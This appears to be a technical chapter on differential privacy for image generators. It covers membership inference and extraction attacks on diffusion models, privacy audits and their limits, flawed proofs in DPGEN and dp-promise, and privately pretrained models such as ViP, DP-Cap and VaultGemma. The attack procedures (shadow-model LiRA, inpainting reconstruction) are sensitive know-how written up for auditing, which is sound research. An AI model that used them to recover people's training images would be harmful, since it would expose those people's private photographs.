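Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, but only if the proof is correct and the code follows it. Attacks on trained models can expose mistakes in either. They also show how much a model reveals without a guarantee.

### Membership inference without privacy protection

The simplest membership inference attack relies on the fact that training lowers a network's error on its training images. The attacker computes the model's loss on an image and answers "member" if the loss is below a threshold. But some images, such as a plain blue sky, are easy to denoise for any model. Nasr and colleagues therefore also used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the loss with what is normal for that particular image:

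1. Train several "shadow models" on random subsets of the data. The researchers trained 16, each on half of CIFAR-10.
2. Compute the image's loss under every shadow model, keeping the models that trained on the image apart from those that did not.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each of the two groups of losses.
4. Compute the loss under the target model, and answer "member" if it fits the first distribution better than the second.

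This attack requires the target model's weights, and the attacker must choose how much diffusion noise to add before measuring the loss. The loss poorly distinguishes training images from others when there is so little noise that the model can denoise any image, or so much that it can denoise none. The attack worked best between time steps 50 and 300 out of 1,000. At step 100, it identified 71% of the training images with a false positive rate of 1%. The same kind of attack finds less than 20% of the training images of a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

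Averaging the loss over 20 noise draws and a mirrored copy of the image raised the attack's true positive rate from 7% to 44% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a separate comparison at the same false positive rate, the true positive rate was 50% for diffusion models and less than 30% for GANs, even though the attacker also had access to the GANs' discriminators, which developers normally don't release.

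Leakage grew during training. As FID fell, the true positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Image quality and the number of passes over the data increased together, so these measurements don't separate their effects. Either way, a developer who trains for the best possible FID should expect an attacker to recognize most of the training set.

The risk also varies from image to image. The easiest images to identify looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest all had an exact duplicate in the dataset, so removing one copy changed little. Some images seem vulnerable whatever the model. The researchers extracted 244 of the same images from both their diffusion models and a GAN, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

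An attacker who already has part of a training image can also try to reconstruct the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images, had a model fill in each one 5,000 times, and used a membership test to pick the ten best attempts. The selected attempts were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on the image than when it had not.

### Attacks on privately trained generators

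Researchers have tested privately trained image generators much less thoroughly. Gong and colleagues describe two examples in their benchmark paper. The PrivImage paper tested its method with existing membership inference attacks. Lin and colleagues measured the distance between Private Evolution's images and the nearest sensitive images, and concluded that the generated images were not copies. That check can detect copying but not membership, and copies were already unlikely because Private Evolution never trains on the sensitive images.

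A failed attack on a private model is also hard to interpret. A CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 97.7 may leak little because it has learned little, as the non-private models did early in training. To attribute the failure to the privacy noise, one would have to show that a non-private model with similar image quality leaks more when attacked.

Strong attacks also take a lot of compute. The benchmark's DPDM run on CIFAR-10 took 20.5 hours on a server with four graphics cards. Training sixteen shadow models the same way would take about two weeks.

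Gong and colleagues did not audit the twelve methods they studied. They explain that most auditing techniques were designed for classifiers, for data other than images, or for DP-SGD, which some of the twelve don't use. They add that the methods already have privacy proofs. This reason is weaker, since they reject another method in the same paper because its proof is wrong. They also say that testing can reveal faulty implementations, and call for research on auditing image generators.

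### From attack success to a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit turns an attack's error rates into a lower bound on the true ε. Solving the limit on membership tests, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The attack results above would contradict a claim that the non-private CIFAR-10 models satisfied ε = 4. A 71% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate implies an ε of at least ln(0.71/0.01), or about 4.3. The stronger attack's 44% at 0.1% implies at least 6.1. These figures are rough because they treat the measured rates as exact.

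A proper audit allows for chance. The auditor trains many models with a certain image and many without it, runs an attack on each, and counts the errors. The attack and its threshold must be fixed in advance. From the counts, the auditor calculates upper confidence limits U_FPR and U_FNR on the false positive and false negative rates. The bound is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − U_FNR) / U_FPR) and ln((1 − δ − U_FPR) / U_FNR)

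or zero if neither is positive.

The number of training runs limits how high this bound can go. If an attack makes no errors in n runs with the image and n without, each limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) at 95% overall confidence. The bounds are then:

| Runs with the image, and as many without | Highest ε that a perfect attack can establish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
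| 100,000 | 10.2 |

The 200 runs in the second row would take 171 days at 20.5 hours each. Such an audit can therefore disprove a claim of ε = 1 in a tolerable amount of compute time, but disproving a claim of ε = 10 would take an infeasible amount.

Inserting artificial images, called canaries, takes less computation because it requires training only one model. Nasr and colleagues generated a pool of random-noise images, added some of them to the training set, and measured how well the trained model's loss distinguished the inserted images from the rest. Their measure, exposure, is roughly the number of bits the model has learned about a canary. It could reach at most 10 bits in this experiment, enough to single out one image among about 1,000, and some canaries reached that maximum after being inserted only twice. Exposure is not a lower bound on ε, and a canary that appears twice tests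 the weaker guarantee for a group of two.

### What a gap between the two numbers means

If an audit's lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, the proof or the code is wrong, apart from the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. A lower bound below the claimed ε is inconclusive, as Zareian Jahromi and colleagues emphasize, because the true ε lies between that bound and the proven upper bound, and a better attack might raise the lower bound.

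Some of the gap between the audited and proven values of ε would remain even with a perfect attack and unlimited training runs. Suppose training follows the Gaussian curve exactly, with μ = 2.0, so that its true privacy budget is (10, 10⁻⁵). The best possible attack then has a true positive rate of 37% at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a lower bound of 3.6 on ε. At 0.1% false positives, the bound is 4.9. It reaches 10 only at a false positive rate of about one in a billion, which is too low to measure by retraining models. An audit that reports ε ≥ 4 for a model with a proven ε of 10 is therefore not evidence that the proof is too pessimistic.

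An auditor who assumes the Gaussian curve can do better by estimating μ as Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR). For the non-private CIFAR-10 models, a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1% gives μ ≈ 2.9, and 44% at 0.1% gives nearly the same value. That corresponds to ε ≈ 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵, almost four times the direct estimate of 4.3. But an unexpected bug, which is what an audit is meant to find, could make the curve wrong.

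The proof also covers a more powerful attacker than most audits simulate, one who sees the noisy gradients of every training step, and it holds for the worst possible dataset. Attacks on a finished model trained on ordinary photographs may fall well short of the bound, which is reassuring for those photographs but not for unusual ones.

### Deduplication and other unproven defences

Removing duplicates is the most obvious defence, since duplicated images are the easiest to extract. Nasr and colleagues used an image-matching tool to remove 5,275 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, retrained, and again generated about a million pictures. The number of training images they could extract fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The comparison may be inexact, because the 1,280 came from 16 models and the paper describes the 986 as coming from one. The researchers expect a larger effect on web-scale datasets,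 where extraction depended much more on duplication.

Deduplication could even make some membership attacks easier. When an image has a duplicate in the training set, it is hard to tell whether that particular copy was included, because the model would train on the duplicate either way. After deduplication, the remaining copy may be as exposed as any other single image.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that DP-SGD with a very loose privacy budget can match or beat heuristic defences, which have no privacy proof. Their experiments used classifiers, so the result may not carry over to diffusion models. It plausibly does, though, because clipping and noise limit every image's influence even when ε is too large to guarantee much. A developer for whom ε = 10 is impractical might therefore still prefer DP-SGD with a looser budget to filtering or deduplication alone.

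Training can fail even with a loose privacy budget. When Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their diffusion models, training failed with either clipping or noise alone. Dockhorn and colleagues avoided these failures by using small networks, large batches and noise multiplicity.

### The errors in DPGEN and dp-promise

Two methods for private image generation appeared with proofs that later researchers rejected. Both proofs overlook something that the training loss uses.

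DPGEN (2022) randomly keeps each training image or swaps it for another from the training set. An image outside that set can never appear in the result of this step, so the claimed differential privacy guarantee fails for every ε.

DPGEN's privacy claim fails even if a small δ is allowed. DPGEN keeps the true image from a list of k candidates with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). With ten candidates and ε = 1, this is 2.7/11.7, or 23%, so δ would have to be at least 0.23.

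Dockhorn and colleagues identify two further errors. First, DPGEN shortens its list of candidates to the images nearest to a noisy version of the true one, so the choice of candidates also reveals something about the true image. Second, the network's training target goes through the random replacement, but the network also receives the noisy image as input, and the proof doesn't count the resulting privacy loss. To confirm their reading of the method, they checked its published code and found the line that picks the replacement from the private training images.

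The other method, *dp-promise* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024), tries to add less privacy noise. Diffusion training already adds Gaussian noise to every image, and they argue that adding privacy noise on top is partly wasteful. They split training into two phases. The network trains normally, without clipping or privacy noise, at time steps with heavy diffusion noise, and with DP-SGD at steps with lighter noise.

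Their privacy claim for the heavy steps treats the noisy picture as the output of a Gaussian mechanism. Two images with d pixel values between −1 and 1 are at most 2√d apart. The diffusion process multiplies the image by √a_t and adds noise with standard deviation √(1 − a_t), so the noisy picture satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

μ = 2 · √(d · a_t / (1 − a_t))

For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072, and μ falls to 2 only when a_t is about 0.0003 and the image is almost pure noise. Wang and colleagues invoke the post-processing property of differential privacy to extend this guarantee to the trained network.

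The formula is correct for someone who sees only the noisy picture. But diffusion training needs the noise as well, because the loss compares the network's guess with the noise that was actually there. Gong and colleagues point out that anyone with the noisy picture y, the noise η and the time step can recover the original image exactly:

x = (y − √(1 − a_t) · η) / √a_t

Post-processing therefore doesn't apply, since the training uses more than the private output. In dp-promise, the input is supposed to be private but the target is not. The last mistake in DPGEN was the reverse, a non-private input used with a supposedly private target.

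Neither refutation includes an attack on a finished model. An attacker who downloads the weights doesn't see the individual noise draws, so recovering a training image may still be difficult. But without a valid proof, the reported ε and comparisons with other methods at the same ε are meaningless. Wang and colleagues had reported image quality 5% to 99% better than earlier methods at equal privacy budgets. Their paper had passed peer review at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, so publication alone is not much assurance that a privacy proof is correct.

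### Shuffled batches and uncounted tuning runs

The program someone runs can also differ from the one a correct proof describes, commonly in how it picks batches. The standard accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which each image enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Many training programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, which is simpler and suits graphics cards better.

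Poisson sampling and shuffling use each image equally often on average, but they differ in how random its participation is. Over the number of steps in one pass through the data, an image has about a 37% chance of never being used under Poisson sampling, whereas shuffling uses it exactly once. Random participation lowered the privacy budget ε of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' MNIST model from about 350 to 10. A program that shuffles its data also benefits from randomness, but not necessarily by as much as the Poisson formula gives, so its true ε can exceed the published one.

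Dockhorn and colleagues state in their appendix that their code draws Poisson batches using Opacus, a software library for private training, but their main text describes a batch as a random subset of fixed size. A programmer who followed the main text and copied the accounting from the appendix would report the wrong privacy budget. Reading the code is a more reliable way to catch this error than an audit, which would probably miss it because the bounds in the table above are too low to distinguish ε = 10 from ε = 12.

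The other discrepancy comes from tuning. Developers usually train many versions with different learning rates, clipping lengths and batch sizes, then publish the one that does best on the sensitive data, which adds to the privacy loss. Gong and colleagues report that existing papers on private image generation leave this loss out of their privacy budgets. Their own benchmark also omits it, though they limit the problem by using each method's default settings.

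Counting only the final training run can greatly understate the privacy loss. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the μ values of separate runs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so twenty runs at μ = 2.0 give a total of μ ≈ 8.9. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this raises ε from 10 to about 77. Twenty runs at ε = 1 give a total ε of about 5.4. These totals apply if all twenty models are published. Publishing only the best model reveals less, but the published ε is still too low.

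Even a single setting can leak information if it is computed from the private data. One of the diffusion recipes that Dockhorn and colleagues tested calls for the standard deviation of the training data. They used a fixed value of √(1/3) instead, because measuring it on the private images would have used part of the privacy budget.

### Scores that are not bounds

The audits so far test whether a model reveals that an image was in its training set. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues instead examine whether the output of a face generator reveals whose photograph someone put into it. Their August 2026 study is also relevant to training audits because it shows how easily a calculation can produce a number called ε that does not measure differential privacy.

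Researchers often compare faces through the embeddings that a face-recognition network computes. To audit a generator, one can collect the embeddings of its outputs for two people and measure how well they separate. The study tests four ways of turning that separation into an ε:

- **Gaussian score:** divide the distance between the two average embeddings by the spread within each person, and put the result into a textbook formula for Gaussian noise.
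- **Density score:** estimate how each embedding coordinate is distributed for each person, take the largest log ratio between the two estimates, and add up the results over all 512 coordinates.
- **Kernel score:** measure the distance between the two sets of embeddings with a method called maximum mean discrepancy, and convert it to ε.
- **Classifier score:** train a classifier to tell the two people apart, and convert its error rates to ε as in an ordinary audit.

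Real face generators have no known ε to compare these scores with, so the researchers built an artificial test with 400 made-up identities and noise of known strength. In one version, every identity produced the same distribution of outputs, so the true ε was zero. The table shows average results for that version. The last column is the number of identity pairs, out of 40, to which the classifier method assigned an infinite ε.

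| Samples per identity | Gaussian score | Density score | Kernel score | Infinite classifier scores, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.6 | 1,526 | 0.003 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 1,210 | 0.003 | 24.7 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 962 | 0.001 | 20.8 |

The Gaussian score is large because two averages of random samples always differ a little, and these differences accumulate over 512 coordinates. With n samples per identity and d coordinates, the score should be about

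√(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) · √(2d/n)

even when nothing leaks. For n = 30 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this is 28.3, close to the measured value.

The infinite scores come from dividing by zero. If the few samples with the highest classifier scores all happen to come from the same person, some threshold gives true positives and no false positives, which makes the formula's denominator zero. This happened in 897 of 1,440 tests, although the classifiers did no better than guessing.

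The kernel score, by contrast, is typically far too low. It is based on a valid lower bound, but when the true ε was above zero, the score was typically only about a thousandth of the true value. The calculation also ignores sampling error, so the score isn't a safe lower bound. It was too high in 18 of 3,060 cases with a true ε of at most 1, once by a factor of almost two.

Only one procedure gave valid bounds. It chooses the classifier and threshold on one part of the data, tests them once on another part, and uses confidence limits for the error rates. No bound exceeded the true ε in 14,400 comparisons, though it was numerically possible for a bound to do so in only about a quarter of them. Many of the bounds were zero. With Gaussian noise and 30 samples per identity, at least half the pairs had positive bounds only once ε reached 64.

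The researchers then applied the methods to two real systems, FaceFusion, which swaps faces, and InstantID, which generates pictures of a given person. Neither is presented as differentially private. On the same pictures, the density score was in the thousands, the Gaussian score between 44 and 93, the kernel score below 0.5 and the classifier score infinite. The valid procedure gave bounds of at most 1.28 for people in the VGGFace2 dataset. For those in CelebA, only nine or ten test pictures per person were available, so every bound was zero, even for the 11 of 20 pairs that the classifier separated perfectly.

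## Images that the public pretraining stage leaves unprotected

Most differentially private generators that make good pictures start from a network already trained, without privacy noise, on a large public collection. The reported ε covers only the fine-tuning images. If the base network memorized a photograph during pretraining, even a small ε does not limit how often the finished model reproduces that photograph.

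### Why ε does not reach the pretraining images

Call the pretraining images P and the sensitive images D. The finished model is M(P, D), and the guarantee is

Pr[M(P, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(P, D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. P is the same on both sides, so the inequality never compares two models that differ in a pretraining image.

If a hospital published Stable Diffusion v1.4 unchanged, the model would satisfy differential privacy for the hospital's scans with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strictest guarantee possible, because it doesn't depend on those scans. Yet researchers extracted 109 training images from this same model in 2023.

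Fine-tuning might overwrite some of what the base network memorized, but nothing guarantees this. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) point out that private fine-tuning does not erase memorized information, and warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The usual methods also change the base network only slightly. Liu and colleagues freeze much of it, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues take fewer training steps when ε is smaller, which probably leaves more of the memorized material intact.

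Experiments on classifiers show that information about pretraining data can survive private fine-tuning. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can query only the fine-tuned model and wants to know whether a certain image was in the pretraining set. The attacker pretrains and fine-tunes shadow models, records the confidence scores they give for every label, and trains a second classifier to infer from those scores whether an image was used in pretraining. The attack succeeded on image classifiers, including some fine-tuned with differential privacy. It assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and can sample from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data distributions. The experiments don't show how much a diffusion model would leak.

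### Who is covered in a text-to-image face generator

The text-to-image model of Liu and colleagues shows how this affects particular people. Its base network was pretrained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, and the private images are the captioned celebrity faces of MM-CelebA-HQ.

Suppose an actor has one photograph in the face dataset and none in LAION-400M. The per-image guarantee covers that photograph and practically rules out a near-copy if the picture is hard to guess. An actor with several photographs in the face dataset has much less protection.

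The privacy guarantee does not cover people whose pictures are in LAION-400M or were used to train the network that compresses and restores the images. Liu and colleagues also leave this network unchanged during fine-tuning.

If the actor's photograph is in both datasets, the guarantee compares a model fine-tuned with the photograph to one fine-tuned without it, but both start from a network that has already trained on it. If that network can reproduce the photograph, the probability of a near-copy may be close to 1 for both models, and the inequality then puts no useful limit on it. Abascal and colleagues describe the same problem for a company that fine-tunes at ε = 0.5. Someone whose record is also in the pretraining data may not get the protection that the company promises.

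Liu and colleagues write that faces in the private dataset will not appear in generated images. This claim is too strong, because the base network may already have learned a celebrity's face from the web, and a per-image guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning a face that occurs in many fine-tuning images. They are more careful elsewhere, noting that they have not tested the model against existing attacks and that it is unclear how well the guarantee protects images that look similar to a private one.

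### The argument against treating web images as public

In *Position* (2022, published at ICML in 2024), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling publicly pretrained models privacy-preserving and stress that the pretraining data receives "absolutely no privacy". They argue that a picture can still carry privacy interests even if it can be downloaded.

People often publish pictures for a particular purpose, such as a portrait for colleagues and clients on a professional homepage or a holiday picture for friends. This does not imply consent to train an image generator, which someone could then use to make fake pornography. Other material is online without the person's knowledge, such as footage from poorly secured surveillance cameras. Even ImageNet, which researchers have studied for years, includes pictures of children and nudity.

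Tramèr and colleagues' main example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number and address the language model GPT-2 can complete. He had included his phone number in a report to the government years earlier. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. When Peter W. complains, the company can only answer that his number was not in the data it chose to protect.

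Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done when someone put the information online, because it can spread that information much more widely. They compare this to doxing, where someone collects scattered personal details and publishes them in one place. They call this a moral argument and set aside legal liability. The argument is more convincing for surveillance footage than for a politician's press photograph.

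They also worry that people who find their own pictures in the output of a "private" model may stop trusting differential privacy, even where it covers all the data, as in the US census.

Many very large models don't fit on a user's own device, so people have to send their private data to a company's servers. The training guarantee doesn't cover that data either.

### Benchmarks whose private images resemble the public ones

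Tramèr and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if every pretraining image were harmless. In many experiments, the "private" images show the same things as the public ones, so the base network has little left to learn. The overlap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for example, is certainly large. Their claim that every CIFAR-10 class has an identical label in ImageNet is slightly too strong for the 1,000-category version, though, where a classifier in the PrivImage paper matched horses to zebras.

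The image classifier CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on any of it. A developer could therefore report 96.2% accuracy at ε = 0 on that dataset. On ImageNet, the best classifier trained from scratch reached about 39% at ε = 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. Those four billion images, treated as public, come from Google's unreleased JFT collection and are harder to obtain than ImageNet, which is treated as private.

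Such results don't show how well private training would work on images that are rare online. Tramèr and colleagues cite BASIC-L, a large web-trained model that was only 59.6% accurate on PCam without further training. They describe PCam as a skin lesion dataset, but it contains lymph node patches in two classes. As counterevidence, they cite private fine-tuning on chest X-rays that came close to the best non-private results, though that study didn't compare it with private training from scratch.

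DPImageBench makes that comparison for image generators. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy far less on Camelyon17 than on CIFAR-10. The objection therefore seems largely right, and a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well a method will work on medical images.

### Checking CelebA against the pretraining data

Public pretraining data that resembles the private dataset makes private training look better than it is, even if the two datasets have no pictures in common. Any pictures they do share undermine the privacy guarantee for the people in them.

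LAION probably contains some CelebA images, since both collections come from the web and celebrity photographs circulate widely, but nobody appears to have published a count. Liu and colleagues use FID to judge how similar a public dataset is to a private one, but FID can't detect shared images.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CelebA and other datasets, and concede that its pretraining data "might partially overlap" with the sensitive images. They respond by testing several public models and comparing methods only within each one. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't protect anyone whose picture is in both sets. They also mention that pretraining a new network on a known public dataset would be cleaner, but consider it too slow and expensive.

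A proper check would need to search the pretraining data for near-duplicates of each CelebA image and for different photographs of the same people. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers who pretrained on JFT first removed near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures from it. That prevents direct copies from inflating the results, but the two collections still contain the same kinds of pictures.

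The proof also depends on which dataset the developer removes duplicates from. Deleting matches from the public set P makes the base network depend on the sensitive set D, because adding one image to D could remove one from P. Pretraining adds no noise to hide that change, so the guarantee fails. Deleting matches from D preserves the guarantee if P stays fixed and the developer checks each sensitive image separately, because neighbouring datasets then still differ by at most one image. Copies of the deleted images remain in P without protection, but the developer no longer claims to protect them.

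### Replies from defenders of public pretraining

The pretraining images need not come from an uncontrolled web crawl. *DP-RDM* gives a licensed dataset as an example of public data, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully curated collections or images whose owners have agreed to their use. But a licence from a photographer doesn't necessarily mean that the person in the picture agreed. Consent also requires a clear explanation of the risk, since people who share data to "improve a product" may not expect other users to see it.

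Tramèr and colleagues doubt that small, curated datasets can replace web-scale data, because much of pretraining's value seems to come from the size of the dataset. The evidence is more encouraging for small image generators. In DPImageBench, pretraining on the 5% of ImageNet that best matched CIFAR-10 worked better than pretraining on all of ImageNet. A company could plausibly license those roughly 60,000 photographs, but a text-to-image model would need a far wider range of images.

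Another reply is that public data is necessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but consider public data the most promising way to get useful large models, and they hope for better-curated datasets. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) notes that the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers falls from above 95% to below 70% at ε = 8 when they use no public images.

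The strongest reply is that a hospital or company that fine-tunes a public model can still protect its own data. A hospital owes its patients protection for their scans, and differential privacy provides it, at least for each image. Without privacy noise, the patients would be exposed as well as the people in the pretraining data. If anyone can already download the base network, the hospital's version reveals nothing new about the pretraining images, since the hospital computes it from that network and its own scans.

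This defence doesn't apply when the base network is secret. Abascal and colleagues describe services where a customer receives a fine-tuned model without access to the pretrained one. Publishing the fine-tuned model could then release information about the pretraining images for the first time. Even with a public base network, the hospital should say whose pictures its ε covers.

### Private pretraining for image recognition

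Adding privacy noise during pretraining would extend the guarantee to the pretraining images. Researchers have done this with hundreds of millions of web images, but for networks that recognize or describe images rather than generate them.

In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained a masked autoencoder on 233 million images, the part of LAION-400M whose links still worked. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in the missing parts of an image after 75% of it has been hidden. Its loss for one image doesn't depend on any other image, so DP-SGD can clip each image's gradient separately. Many other methods for learning from unlabelled images compare the images in a batch with one another, which makes separate clipping difficult.

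Yu and colleagues first trained the network without privacy noise on about a million computer-generated textures, to teach it simple visual structure without using anyone's photograph. They then trained it on the web images at ε = 8, with one image as the privacy unit and δ = 1/(2N), where N is the number of images.

A single linear layer, trained on top of the frozen network to measure what it had learned, classified ImageNet photographs with 55.7% accuracy. This is close to the 56.5% of AlexNet, a non-private classifier from 2012, and well below the 67.5% of SimCLR, a more recent non-private method. Much of the 55.7% came from the textures, since training on them alone gave 49.8%. Private training needed large batches to improve on that starting point. With 8,192 images per batch instead of 98,304, it lowered accuracy to 43.9%.

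The network can also serve as the base for private fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet at ε = 8 and reached 50.3% accuracy, about 11 points above the best earlier result without pretraining. The pretraining and fine-tuning photographs then both have a privacy guarantee. If a photograph occurs in both sets, simple composition adds the two budgets, for a total ε of 16.

Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, trained a network called DP-Cap to predict captions instead of missing pixels. A caption summarizes what matters in a picture, so the network can ignore irrelevant detail. They removed near-duplicates and blurred faces in LAION-2B, then trained on 233 million of its image-caption pairs in batches of 1.3 million. The privacy guarantee was ε = 8 for each pair.

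On the same linear test, DP-Cap reached 63.4% and a larger version reached 65.8%, compared with 77.5% for the same method without privacy. A stricter privacy budget reduced accuracy more when labelled data was scarce. With ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 57.9% without privacy, 31.8% at ε = 8 and 19.9% at ε = 1. When the network had to name the object without any labelled examples, accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 25.2% without privacy.

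Sander and colleagues also show how much private pretraining depends on the amount of data. With only 2.3 million pairs at the same ε, DP-Cap's accuracy in naming objects fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

### VaultGemma and private pretraining for text

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in 2025, applies the idea to text. Sinha and colleagues trained it with DP-SGD from the start on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The privacy budget is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

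The guarantee applies to individual sequences, not to whole documents or people. A long document can span several sequences, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training mixture, with each repeat counted as a separate unit. On the Gaussian curve, the budget corresponds to μ ≈ 0.33, so a membership test with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.3% of single sequences. Seven occurrences of a sequence multiply μ to about 2.3 and raise that limit to about 50%. Even then, a text with a prior chance of 10⁻¹² of being guessed has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being copied.

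The table compares the three models with non-private ones. The ViP result comes from a later run by Sander and colleagues on their deduplicated images, because they also trained a masked autoencoder on those images without privacy. The image results are accuracies on the linear ImageNet test, and the text result is accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

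| Model | Training data | Privacy unit | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 233 million images | one image | 8 | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| DP-Cap | 233 million image-caption pairs | one pair | 8 | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| VaultGemma | 13 trillion tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 39.1% | 61.0% (Gemma 3 1B) |

The VaultGemma comparison is less exact, since Gemma 3 1B is a newer model with a different training method. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma scored 39.1% on HellaSwag, below GPT-2's 47.9%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 6.0% for GPT-2 and 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B.

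*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measured factual accuracy. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

Sinha and colleagues tested memorization by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some. This is consistent with the guarantee, although a weaker model might also copy less for other reasons.

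### No web-scale image generator with private pretraining

No one appears to have published a web-scale image generator pretrained with differential privacy. The existing methods fine-tune a public model, retrieve images from a private database or query an existing generator. Dockhorn and colleagues' ImageNet run used no public images, but it trained on less than a hundredth as many photographs as ViP or DP-Cap.

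Privacy noise may not be the main obstacle at web scale. With DP-Cap's noise multiplier of 0.728, a network with Stable Diffusion's 890 million weights would receive noise of length 0.728 · C · √890,000,000 ≈ 22,000C in each step. The summed gradients of 1.3 million images could have a length of up to 1,300,000C. As a fraction of that maximum, the noise would be about 85 times smaller than in the MNIST run of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues.

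Computation is a more obvious difficulty. DP-Cap processed about 7.4 billion examples in 5,708 steps. With the same number of images, averaging each image's loss over 32 noise levels, as Dockhorn and colleagues did, would mean processing about 240 billion noisy images. It is also unknown whether a diffusion model can learn varied photographs in so few steps, or without the advantage DP-Cap gets from predicting short captions.

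Even if training succeeded, a per-image guarantee would do little to protect people who appear in many photographs. Sander and colleagues blurred faces, which protects people when the model being trained is a recognition network, but a generator trained on blurred faces would learn to draw blurred faces.

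## Training methods that protect the person instead of the image

To protect people who appear in many photographs, a developer has to make the person the privacy unit, so that the published ε applies to all of someone's images together. With DP-SGD, the developer can either cap the number of images per person and add enough noise to hide that many images, or sample people instead of images and clip each person's combined gradient.

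### Two ways to change DP-SGD

Before training, the developer caps the number of images per person at some number b, then runs ordinary DP-SGD on what remains. Removing a person then removes at most b images, so group privacy turns the per-image guarantee into a per-person one. To reach a per-person budget of (ε, δ), Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training with a per-image budget of (ε/b, δ/b). The training code stays the same, which is convenient because the common libraries for private training only support per-image guarantees.

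Suppose each person contributes at most b images, and the per-image privacy budget is set by dividing the per-person targets for ε and δ by b. This rule gets ε right but understates the per-person δ, because the group privacy formula multiplies δ by more than b. With b = 20, the formula gives a per-person δ about 1.7 times the target at a per-person ε of 1, and about 1,700 times the target at an ε of 10. Dividing μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, by b instead avoids the error.

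Per-person clipping changes the training step itself:

1. Pick a batch of people, each with the same probability.
2. For each person in the batch, compute the gradients of her images and average them.
3. Clip this average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise, and update the weights.

The privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with people in place of images. But the program has to track which images belong to which person while it loads data, forms batches and clips gradients. Ponomareva and colleagues report that none of the well-known libraries supports this tracking yet.

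### An example with 10,000 people

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people with 20 images each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume training takes one step that uses every image, with a privacy budget of (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁶). The noise added to each coordinate of the summed gradients then needs a standard deviation of about 4.2 times the most that one privacy unit (an image or a person) can change that sum.

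| Guarantee and method | Protected units | Largest effect of one unit | Noise | Longest possible sum | Noise relative to that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | 200,000 | C | 4.2C | 200,000C | 0.0021% |
| Per person, cap of 20 images | 10,000 | 20C | 84C | 200,000C | 0.042% |
| Per person, cap of 1 image | 10,000 | C | 4.2C | 10,000C | 0.042% |
| Per person, combined gradient clipped | 10,000 | C | 4.2C | 10,000C | 0.042% |

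Protecting people instead of images raises the relative noise 20-fold, whichever method the developer uses. By comparison, a sevenfold increase in noise more than tripled the FID of Dockhorn and colleagues' CelebA model.

The methods differ in how close the gradients come to their maximum length. In the earlier example for noise multiplicity, clipping shortened the useful part of an image's gradient from 1 to 0.32 because the random part had length 3. Averaging 20 such gradients before clipping shrinks the random part to 0.67, so clipping leaves a useful part of 0.83, which is 2.6 times as much signal for the same noise. The gain is smaller if a person's photographs closely resemble one another, because their random parts then don't cancel. It is also smaller in a diffusion model that uses noise multiplicity, which already removes some of this randomness.

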